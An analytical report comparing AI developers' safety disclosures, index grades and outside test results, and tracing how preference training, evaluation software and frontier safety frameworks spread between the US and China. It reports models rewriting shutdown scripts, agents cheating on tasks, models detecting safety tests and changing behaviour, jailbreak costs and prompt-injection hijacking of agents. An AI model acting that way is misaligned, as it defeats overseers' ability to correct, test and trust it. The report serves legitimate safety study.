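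China Economic Review gives no comparable count for American or European companies, which also release many minor models, so the 3.6% figure alone is not enough to conclude that Chinese companies disclose less than foreign ones. Chinese companies probably do disclose less, at least about their major models, since the leading American developers usually publish a system card with each major model and laws in California and the EU now require some disclosure. To compare countries properly, researchers would need to ask the same questions about companies in each.

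### Grades for nine companies

*AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute collected evidence from public documents, benchmark results and a survey until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

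| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
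| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The other three domains cover safety frameworks, governance, and plans for preventing AI from threatening human survival. No company got better than a D+ for those plans.

The Index mainly measures how companies behave, and only four of its 37 indicators are benchmarks of how their models behave. Others concern whistleblowers, bug bounties, privacy and lobbying. A company can therefore improve its score without making its models harder to misuse. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after making several changes, including publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

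All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, the domain that covers testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders test. The experts could give credit only for tests they knew about, so an F may mean that a company did no testing or that it did not disclose the results. The institute also thought the Chinese companies' ratings reflected Chinese regulation more than any safety leadership of their own.

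A few indicators reward cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. These indicators do not seem to have mattered much for the Chinese companies. Z.AI answered the survey and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores are almost identical.

Mistral's last place is some evidence against the idea that strict European law produces safe European companies. But Mistral is only one company, and the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The next few editions will be a better test of the law.

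### Concordia AI's monitor

Concordia AI tests the models themselves through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Each model gets a capability score, for how well it performs tasks that could contribute to serious harm, and a safety score, for how well it refuses harmful requests or avoids harmful behaviour. A "risk index" combines the two, so a model can become riskier while its safeguards stay the same if its capabilities in biology or hacking improve.

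In 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a "45-degree line", meaning that safety should improve as fast as capability. Labenz compares the monitor's charts with that line. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese models are visibly below it, and few people in the Chinese field dispute this.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an early summary of the results, reported that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. For cyberattacks, the indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. National averages would have hidden both that improvement and the steadiness of the two American companies.

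Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, covering 47 models and adding harmful manipulation as a fifth area. According to AI Safety in China, an August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes in measurement, since the platform had been updated less than a month earlier. But models' abilities had also grown quickly, and they can outpace a developer's safeguards even when those safeguards are steadily improving.

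In November, Concordia published a much closer look at one model, which DeepSeek had paid for. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in every area:

| Risk area | What Concordia AI found in DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
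|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biological | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest models |
| Harmful manipulation | Manipulates less covertly than its predecessor, but is clearly more willing than other models to persuade people on harmful topics |
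| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases |

DeepSeek agreed Concordia's fee in advance and could not review, change or veto the findings. These terms gave Concordia more independence than METR had for its GPT-5 report, which needed OpenAI's approval. But Concordia, unlike METR, charged for its work and has an incentive to keep DeepSeek as a client. Concordia also tested the model by sending it requests and could not examine how DeepSeek had trained it.

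If "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, these results came out fifteen weeks after that date. They were too late for SemiAnalysis's count and would not have qualified as disclosure by launch anyway.

### Government testers and what they publish

Government tests are another check on what companies disclose. In its test of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, CAISI, the American testing centre, measured how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document so that the agent will follow them while working for somebody else. CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks. It found the most effective one for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, then measured how often that attack worked in scenarios it had not used to choose the attacks. This is a reasonable approximation of how criminals work, because they also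 test their attacks before using them.

Z.AI had reported no results of its own on agent security, so a customer might look first to CAISI's test. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking was similarly useful because it covered the model's safeguards as well as its ability.

Governments have published less that would help people compare American developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly models' abilities have grown. In 2023 the best models could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually need ten years or more. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. But the report's main charts track the best result so far from any model, so they don't help someone choose between two companies.

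Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building their own benchmark in July, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns. Results on those subjects could be useful to customers without showing whether a model would help make a weapon.

The published record may therefore make Chinese models look worse than a complete record would. CAISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model or publish what it finds, but much of what it learns about unreleased American models stays private. CAISI might publish a flaw it found in GLM but report the same flaw in Gemini only by private email.

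### Two strong companies or a strong country?

Labenz accepts that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead. Without them, he says, "the story would look a lot more muddled". He cites Concordia's monitor and the work of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests how easily people can jailbreak models. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, so listeners might be wary of an argument that makes the company look good, but they can easily check it against other people's figures.

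The rough calculation below uses the Index, which includes five American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American, and three Chinese ones. The domain figures are letter grades converted to numbers in the usual American way, so they are less exact than the overall scores.

| Average score | Five American companies | American companies without OpenAI and Anthropic | Three Chinese companies |
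|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 0.90 | 1.37 |

Removing the two companies cuts the overall American lead by 44%, from 1.04 points to 0.59. Removing Google DeepMind as well reduces it to about 0.25 points, so the three companies together account for most of the lead.

Removing the best companies from only one side is also somewhat unfair, since it will shrink almost any lead. Medians avoid this problem because a couple of very high scores barely affect them. The median American company, Google DeepMind, scores 2.01 and the median Chinese company, Alibaba, scores 0.87. The gap of 1.14 points is slightly bigger than the gap between the averages.

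Labenz's claim fits the scores for current harms much better. This domain contains the benchmarks of model behaviour, and the American lead in it is only 0.11 points. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic turns that into a Chinese lead of 0.47. Part of the reason may be that the domain also covers military use of AI and the handling of serious incidents, for which the experts criticised American companies. Still, most of the national difference in the Index comes from whether companies test for severe dangers and disclose that testing, and Chinese companies' models look considerably better than their disclosures.

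Jailbreak tests are closer to what Labenz had in mind. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. The Fable 5 result came a month after Anthropic replaced the classifier that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. The safeguards that held may still be breakable, because the British testers have found major gaps in every leading model they have examined.

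All four of these models are American, so the test confirms only half of Labenz's argument, that safeguards differ enormously within the United States. According to Cognitive Revolution, Gleave's work puts Chinese models below Gemini and Grok. Some difference between the countries therefore remains without the two leading American models, though it must be much smaller than the difference between Fable 5 and the average Chinese model.

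Later tests by Gray Swan, an American AI security company, found a similar spread. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse, and the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. These are its results for three models it tested in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheating by agents |
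|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Small percentages matter because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 to have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards, and about 11 for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies ban suspicious accounts, so these figures are only a rough guide to the difference in effort.

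Gray Swan also ran a public competition in the second half of November, in which participants tried to break 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was also an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

Cheating rates vary even more. Gray Swan gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, but Google's newer models cheated 8.0% and 18.6% of the time, so Google's models differ more from each other than its best model differs from OpenAI's.

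Safeguards in released models are better compared by company than by country, and sometimes by individual model. American university links, donors and laws are much the same for Google as for OpenAI, so they are unlikely to explain why some American safeguards are weaker. Google and xAI probably did not lack access to knowledge of stronger safeguards either. The minimum standard that FAR.AI proposed alongside its results consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products, and both companies could have hired people who understood such defences. They may have given these defences a lower priority, or been less willing to annoy legitimate users.

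Which comparison matters depends on the danger. A comparison of what ordinary people will encounter should include OpenAI, whose chatbot is among the most popular in the world. An attacker, however, will look for the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job, regardless of national averages or where the model comes from.

### Models that recognise tests

These results are reliable only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, checked this by placing models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that several Chinese models detected the test and adjusted their behaviour. Scores for this "evaluation awareness" varied sharply between models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. *Like US models, Chinese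 AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

This makes improvement over time hard to interpret. If a Chinese developer's new model misbehaves less than its old one, the developer may have trained it better, or the model may have become better at detecting tests. Comparisons between countries have the same problem whenever one country's models detect tests more often than the other's. Concordia found frequent evaluation awareness in DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, including on its shutdown test, and warned readers to interpret those results with care. The model's true rate of resisting shutdown could be above 40%.

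Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters less in jailbreak tests, because if it explains how to make a nerve agent, the explanation is dangerous either way.

Results can also go out of date. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, describes repeated tests of models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. The tests used 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Most scores stayed level, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. This was an improvement for biologists, but a document published at launch could not have included it.

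### Safeguards that the user can remove

A company that runs its own model can change safeguards like that overnight. It can also watch for suspicious users and ban them. Developers lose this control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Concordia's test of DeepSeek shows how much a model's safety can depend on the guardrails around it. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology, and cut the rate at which the model rewrote shutdown scripts from 40% to 12%. With guardrails, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave the guardrails out.

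A closed model may have the same weakness beneath its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's model that SecureBio received on 26 October, three weeks before release. The nonprofit asked the model for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. The model always refused with OpenAI's full safeguards in place, but an early version rarely refused when the outer classifiers were switched off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

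Customers would not have noticed the problem, because the classifiers caught those requests. The same finding would have been alarming if OpenAI had planned to publish the weights. A test of the finished service can therefore be reassuring for a closed model but nearly worthless for an open-weight one.

Chinese regulation focuses on the services companies offer to users. Labenz finds this more reasonable than American critics usually acknowledge. The largest open-weight models are too big for a laptop, so a teenager in distress will be talking to some company's chatbot, and the regulator can require that company to protect its users. The argument is much weaker when the user is a criminal group or a foreign government that can rent computers powerful enough to run these models.

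Labenz also describes Chinese officials as confident that they could withdraw a dangerous model inside China. They could press cloud companies to stop hosting it, remove it from download sites and perhaps find secret operators by their electricity use. Other governments have much less control over the internet, so a release that China could reverse at home would be permanent abroad. A disease engineered abroad with the model's help could still spread to China.

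A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be part of the model. The most prominent attempt so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained without cyberattack material. According to Willison, the model was available only through Moonshot's service when it launched in October 2026, and the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's benchmarks, it performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

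The cuts lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The second figure matters more to anyone whose software the model might attack.

This method may be especially hard to apply to hacking. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot's customers pay for. The model can probably derive some of the missing techniques from its general knowledge of code. Moonshot's scores also do not measure how much retraining an attacker would need to restore the lost ability. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment resisted retraining well, but they were far smaller and the knowledge they lacked was about biology.

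Moonshot nevertheless disclosed more than most companies do. A developer that claims a safeguard works should ideally compare the released model with a version that lacks the safeguard. Moonshot published results for both versions, even though they make the effect look modest. An outside test of the same two versions would be better still, but only Moonshot can supply the one without the safeguard.

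Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and remove that part before release. Cognitive Revolution describes work on this approach by Anthropic and the American company AE Studio, and a very similar Chinese proposal that Labenz saw presented in Shanghai. A developer could keep the full model for trusted biologists and publish the version without the dangerous knowledge. With this approach, Moonshot might have avoided choosing between a worse programming assistant and a better hacking tool, provided that programming and hacking skills can be separated.

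### Where disclosures and tests disagree

Companies that disclose a lot often have better safeguards, but there are important exceptions. The table compares the Index's grades for risk assessment with some of the outside tests:

| Developer | Risk assessment grade | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's test |
| OpenAI | C+ | GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held; GPT-6.2 Astra's agents rarely cheat |
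| Google DeepMind | C+ | Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300; Gemini 3.8 Flash often cheats |
| xAI | D- | Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 |
| DeepSeek | F | V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails is at least as safe as comparable open-weight models |

The mismatch between grades and safeguards is clearest at Google DeepMind, which received the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI but had safeguards that were far easier to break. A company earns the grade by looking for danger, and it can find a weakness, describe it carefully and still release the model. The mismatch supports the prediction that documents spread faster than the conduct they describe. Weak professional links are a poor explanation for it, because all three companies are American-owned and have broadly similar staff.

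DeepSeek's mismatch is smaller and in the other direction. It had published no safety framework and got an F on the Index, but its guarded model compares well with other open-weight models. That is a modest standard, and the Index stopped collecting evidence in June, before DeepSeek released this version. DeepSeek has since paid for a public test that it could not veto, which the Index rewards. Its next grade may show whether that was a change of policy or a single report.

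Some dangers may also be covered by neither company disclosures nor outside tests. Z.AI had disclosed nothing about hijacking, and customers had information on that danger only because a foreign government, through CAISI, chose to test for it. Nobody has an obvious reason to test the hundreds of smaller models in SemiAnalysis's count. Most are probably harmless, but a few may be good enough at one dangerous task to pose a risk, and neither their developers' websites nor the public league tables would show which ones.

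## Tracing three practices across borders

Test results show how well a released model's safeguards hold, but seldom where its developer learned to build them. Tracing a practice from its origin to its use abroad can fill in some of that history. Three practices are useful to compare because their costs and commercial benefits differ widely. Training a model on people's preferences makes it a better product. Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, is free. A frontier safety framework may oblige a company to hold back a model it could have sold. If cost and commercial value matter more than national institutions, the first two practices should have spread almost everywhere, while the third should have been adopted mainly in writing.

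### Training on human preferences

Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for what makes an answer good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), a team mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, turned such choices into a training method. People watched pairs of short clips in which a program played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, and chose the clip they preferred. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The first program then learned to earn high scores from the reward model, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did.

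The reward model gives each option a score, r. The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A leads by three points, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

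OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so a company could please customers more with a model less than a hundredth of the size. OpenAI was already selling access to InstructGPT models when the paper came out in March 2022, and it trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

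At first the method spread partly through people changing jobs. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which published its own version of the method in April 2022. Jan Leike, another co-author, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Chinese developers could draw on the papers and, from November 2022, the example of ChatGPT. Tsinghua researchers and the company now called Z.AI reported using human feedback in ChatGLM-6B, which they released in March 2023.

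A Stanford team then made the method much simpler. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It compares how likely the model in training is to give an answer with how likely it was to do so at the start, and uses that ratio as the score:

r = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Putting these scores into the first formula gives a direct training rule that makes the preferred answer relatively more likely and the rejected one less likely. Engineers no longer need delicate trial and error with several large models in memory at once.

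Developers' own reports show how quickly both versions spread:

| Model | Developer's base | Date | Method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | United States | March 2022 | Reward model |
| ChatGLM-6B | China | March 2023 | Human feedback, with few details |
| Llama 2 | United States | July 2023 | Reward models |
| Qwen | China | September 2023 | Reward model |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | France | December 2023 | DPO |
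| DeepSeek LLM | China | January 2024 | DPO |
| Llama 3 | United States | April 2024 | DPO, among other methods |

Distance and nationality seem to have had little effect on how quickly DPO spread. It went from Stanford to Mistral in a little over six months and to DeepSeek in about seven. Meta, whose offices are a few miles from Stanford, reported using it in its main models about three months after DeepSeek did.

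The dates also fit the prediction that a company's own practices reach its products sooner than practices from universities do, but take longer to reach other companies. OpenAI used its method immediately, whereas Chinese developers needed at least a year. But DPO had an easier start because, by May 2023, developers already had preference data and staff who knew how to use it, and ChatGPT's success had given them a strong reason to try.

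Developers could adopt preference training without adopting its safety purpose. Even OpenAI told the contractors who ranked answers for training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2, and DeepSeek collected preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Mistral, by contrast, warned at Mixtral's launch that the model would follow any instructions unless prompted to moderate its answers. Mistral had adopted the Stanford method promptly and used it mainly to make a more obedient assistant. Chinese developers can likewise use preference training to teach a model which political answers the regulator will accept.

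Knowledge has also moved in the other direction. In February 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, which reduces the computing needed for this kind of training. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer is credited according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The average replaces a separate large model that would otherwise estimate the expected score. Mistral used a modified version in Magistral, its 2025 reasoning model. Both companies applied the method largely to mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers, so a kind of training that began as a way to convey human wishes is now partly done without human judges.

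### Inspect and the Shanghai assessment

A test in Inspect has three parts, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal. A dataset holds the tasks and the desired answers, "solvers" give the model the tasks, and "scorers" grade the results. In a test of an AI agent, a solver may let the model search the web, open files and run code over dozens of steps. Inspect keeps detailed logs, so another team can see why an agent failed or repeat the test on a different model.

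The British institute made Inspect free in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to the main program, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its own software, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code in return.

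UK AISI also reports that companies and other government institutions use Inspect, but it doesn't name any frontier developers or governments. The evidence of adoption is therefore much better for specialist testers than for the companies whose models they test. The institute has an interest in showing that its software is popular, but METR and Apollo have no obvious reason to rely on a poor tool.

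The clearest case abroad is Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese state-backed laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from seven developers for severe risks. Eight of the models were Chinese, nine American and one French. The researchers ran most of their general ability tests in OpenCompass, a Chinese platform, and used Inspect for two tests of agents. One, GAIA, has 165 practical questions that may require browsing or reading files. The other has 307 problems from an American programming olympiad. The researchers used an agent that comes with Inspect, limited it to 75 messages per test, and ran each task in a separate container so that a mistake could not affect other tasks.

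AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* mentions Shanghai's use of Inspect as a sign of convergence with British and American practice, but it is a small sign. Under the laboratory's scoring rules, the two tests made up less than a tenth of a model's capability score, and they measured general ability rather than danger. The laboratory seems to have used Inspect where its usual Chinese platform was less suitable and kept that platform for everything else.

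The wider assessment drew more on foreign ideas than on foreign software. It covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. It used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For most models, the laboratory could not rule out that they had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. It also found that safety scores for hacking, manipulation and collusion had gradually fallen in newer models.

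These results are from July 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. The laboratory's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added harder hacking scenarios and tests of agents that change for the worse as they accumulate memories and tools. It also tested ways to reduce the risks it found.

Shanghai AI Lab could download Inspect, but it lacked the British institute's relationships with developers. It tested American closed models through interfaces available to any paying customer, whereas the institute had received unreleased models and versions without safeguards. The software also left out much of the unwritten knowledge needed to test models safely on a large scale. UK AISI describes such work as "rarely documented" and says each new team has to develop it from scratch. In June 2026 the institute published parts of its own methods and infrastructure,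 including advice on isolating dangerous tests and auditing calls to developers' models. This fits what Ergas called diffusion-oriented policy, although he classed Britain among the mission-oriented countries.

### Frontier safety frameworks and company pledges

Unusually, the idea for frameworks came from outside the companies they would restrict. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the concept to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, promising to strengthen safeguards as its models became more dangerous and to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published its first version a few months later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American developers founded, gives much the same history in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

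In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments used the AI summit in Seoul to spread the idea. Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Mistral and Z.AI, then known as Zhipu. They promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish frameworks stating the level at which risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

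Seven months later, in December 2024, a larger group of seventeen Chinese companies signed the industry alliance's commitments, which AI Frontiers describes as closely mirroring the Seoul text. A second round in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign. That autumn, AI Frontiers found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

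Two later comparisons show a similar gap. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists framework documents for five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. METR's list, from around the end of 2025, has twelve companies, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but none from China or the EU. The gap is hard to attribute to China's political system alone, because Mistral, a French company, is also missing from the list.

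Companies can gain recognition for a pledge before it changes anything. China Daily, for example, reported that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had highlighted the seventeen companies' commitments. Writing a full framework has also become easy. METR (2025) released a public-domain sample with example language and placeholders, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. This helps small developers that lack policy staff, but it makes a polished framework weak evidence of careful thought. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore judges the documents against 65 criteria taken from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The wording of the frameworks matters because legislators now use them as a reference.

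The American frameworks came from the companies that would have to follow them. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, an intermediary, wrote a detailed framework first, in July 2025, and produced a second version a year later. Z.AI joined Concordia in writing a companion for open-weight models sixteen months after the first version. National structure may not have prevented the idea from spreading, but it affected who could take it up. Shanghai AI Lab could not promise that DeepSeek or Alibaba would follow a rule it wrote about suspending models.

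### An American and a Chinese text compared

The companion guidance can be set beside version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which the company adopted in February 2026:

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Guidance by Concordia AI and Z.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Dangerous abilities, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help with biological weapons | Red lines for unacceptable outcomes, with a wider safety margin for open-weight models |
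| When to stop | Delay if Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Suspend or postpone release if a model crosses a red line |
| Outside checks | Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances | Audits with full access to the weights, and the most intensive checks for models beyond the closed frontier |
| Status | Company policy that Anthropic can amend | Recommendations to developers |

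As written, the Chinese text now has the simpler stopping rule. Anthropic's original promise to pause did not depend on what competitors were doing, but version 3 makes delay depend partly on the company's lead. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. This may be right, but the company that first adopted the practice has now weakened its most demanding part. Anthropic also added duties that are much less demanding than a pause, including public risk reports every few months.

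The Chinese rule is strict partly because it binds nobody. Tse and colleagues recommend suspension but promise nothing about Z.AI's next model. The rule's thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. Developers are supposed to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what a skilled attacker could make it do. They are supposed to weigh those risks against society's resilience, such as its defences against hacking and whether companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. This makes sense for a service in a single country, but anyone in the world can download open weights. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country, but Tse and colleagues do not say whether developers should do this.

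Another weakness in the rules on outside checks is that the guidance reserves its most intensive evaluation, with a third-party audit and continuous monitoring, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Open-weight models still trail by months, so no current model would qualify. The guidance does call for hostile retraining of every frontier open-weight model before release, to reveal what an attacker could extract. It also notes that risk can add up even if each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last.

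Z.AI has acted on some of this advice. In August 2026 it said it was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could be misused. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. An open-weight developer loses attention and customers when it delays a release, so this was more than a change of wording. Z.AI also acted three months before the guidance appeared, whereas the hypothesis predicts that guidance comes first. But Z.AI still published the weights, and its account does not show whether any test result could have stopped the release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted some models to trusted partners, so Z.AI may have been copying their launches rather than the text of any framework.

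### Personal contacts and intermediaries

Alternatively, practices may spread through people who know each other, whatever the cost. The history of frameworks offers plenty of support for this. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 preference paper, left OpenAI and founded the research group from which METR emerged. His co-author Amodei was running Anthropic when it adopted METR's idea. The first two organisations to develop frameworks were therefore led or founded by people who had worked together on preference training.

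Concordia AI has played a similar role between China and other countries. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke at the Seoul summit and, according to Concordia AI, called for an international consensus on red lines. Red lines were central to the framework Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab the following year. For the open-weight guidance, Concordia held a workshop in Paris and another in Shanghai with the American nonprofit FAR.AI. Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, gave feedback on the guidance, so there was a direct personal link between the research on data filtering and the Chinese recommendation to use it.

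The same people meet repeatedly through international AI safety work. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, lists a steering committee of fourteen. Five of the members, including Tse and Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, work at Chinese organisations. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum is also on the committee, and Casper was a lead writer of the statement. Casper and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng also belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2026, 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported that more than twenty experts and policymakers had attended a Shanghai forum where several safety reports were released together. An idea can get from a California nonprofit to a Beijing office through this group without any formal agreement between governments.

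Concordia visited OpenAI in October 2026 and briefed staff on Chinese safety work. According to Maxwell, who summarises reporting by Politico, the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind had taken part in other discussions that Concordia hosted. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow AI development if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

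The answers to those questions are not in papers or free software. Somebody who knows the Chinese companies can provide them, although Concordia's staff cannot speak for the companies or the government. The visit may therefore have improved OpenAI's understanding of Chinese intentions without giving it a new safety method. Neither Concordia nor OpenAI has publicly attributed a product change to the visit, though two months is a short time for one to appear.

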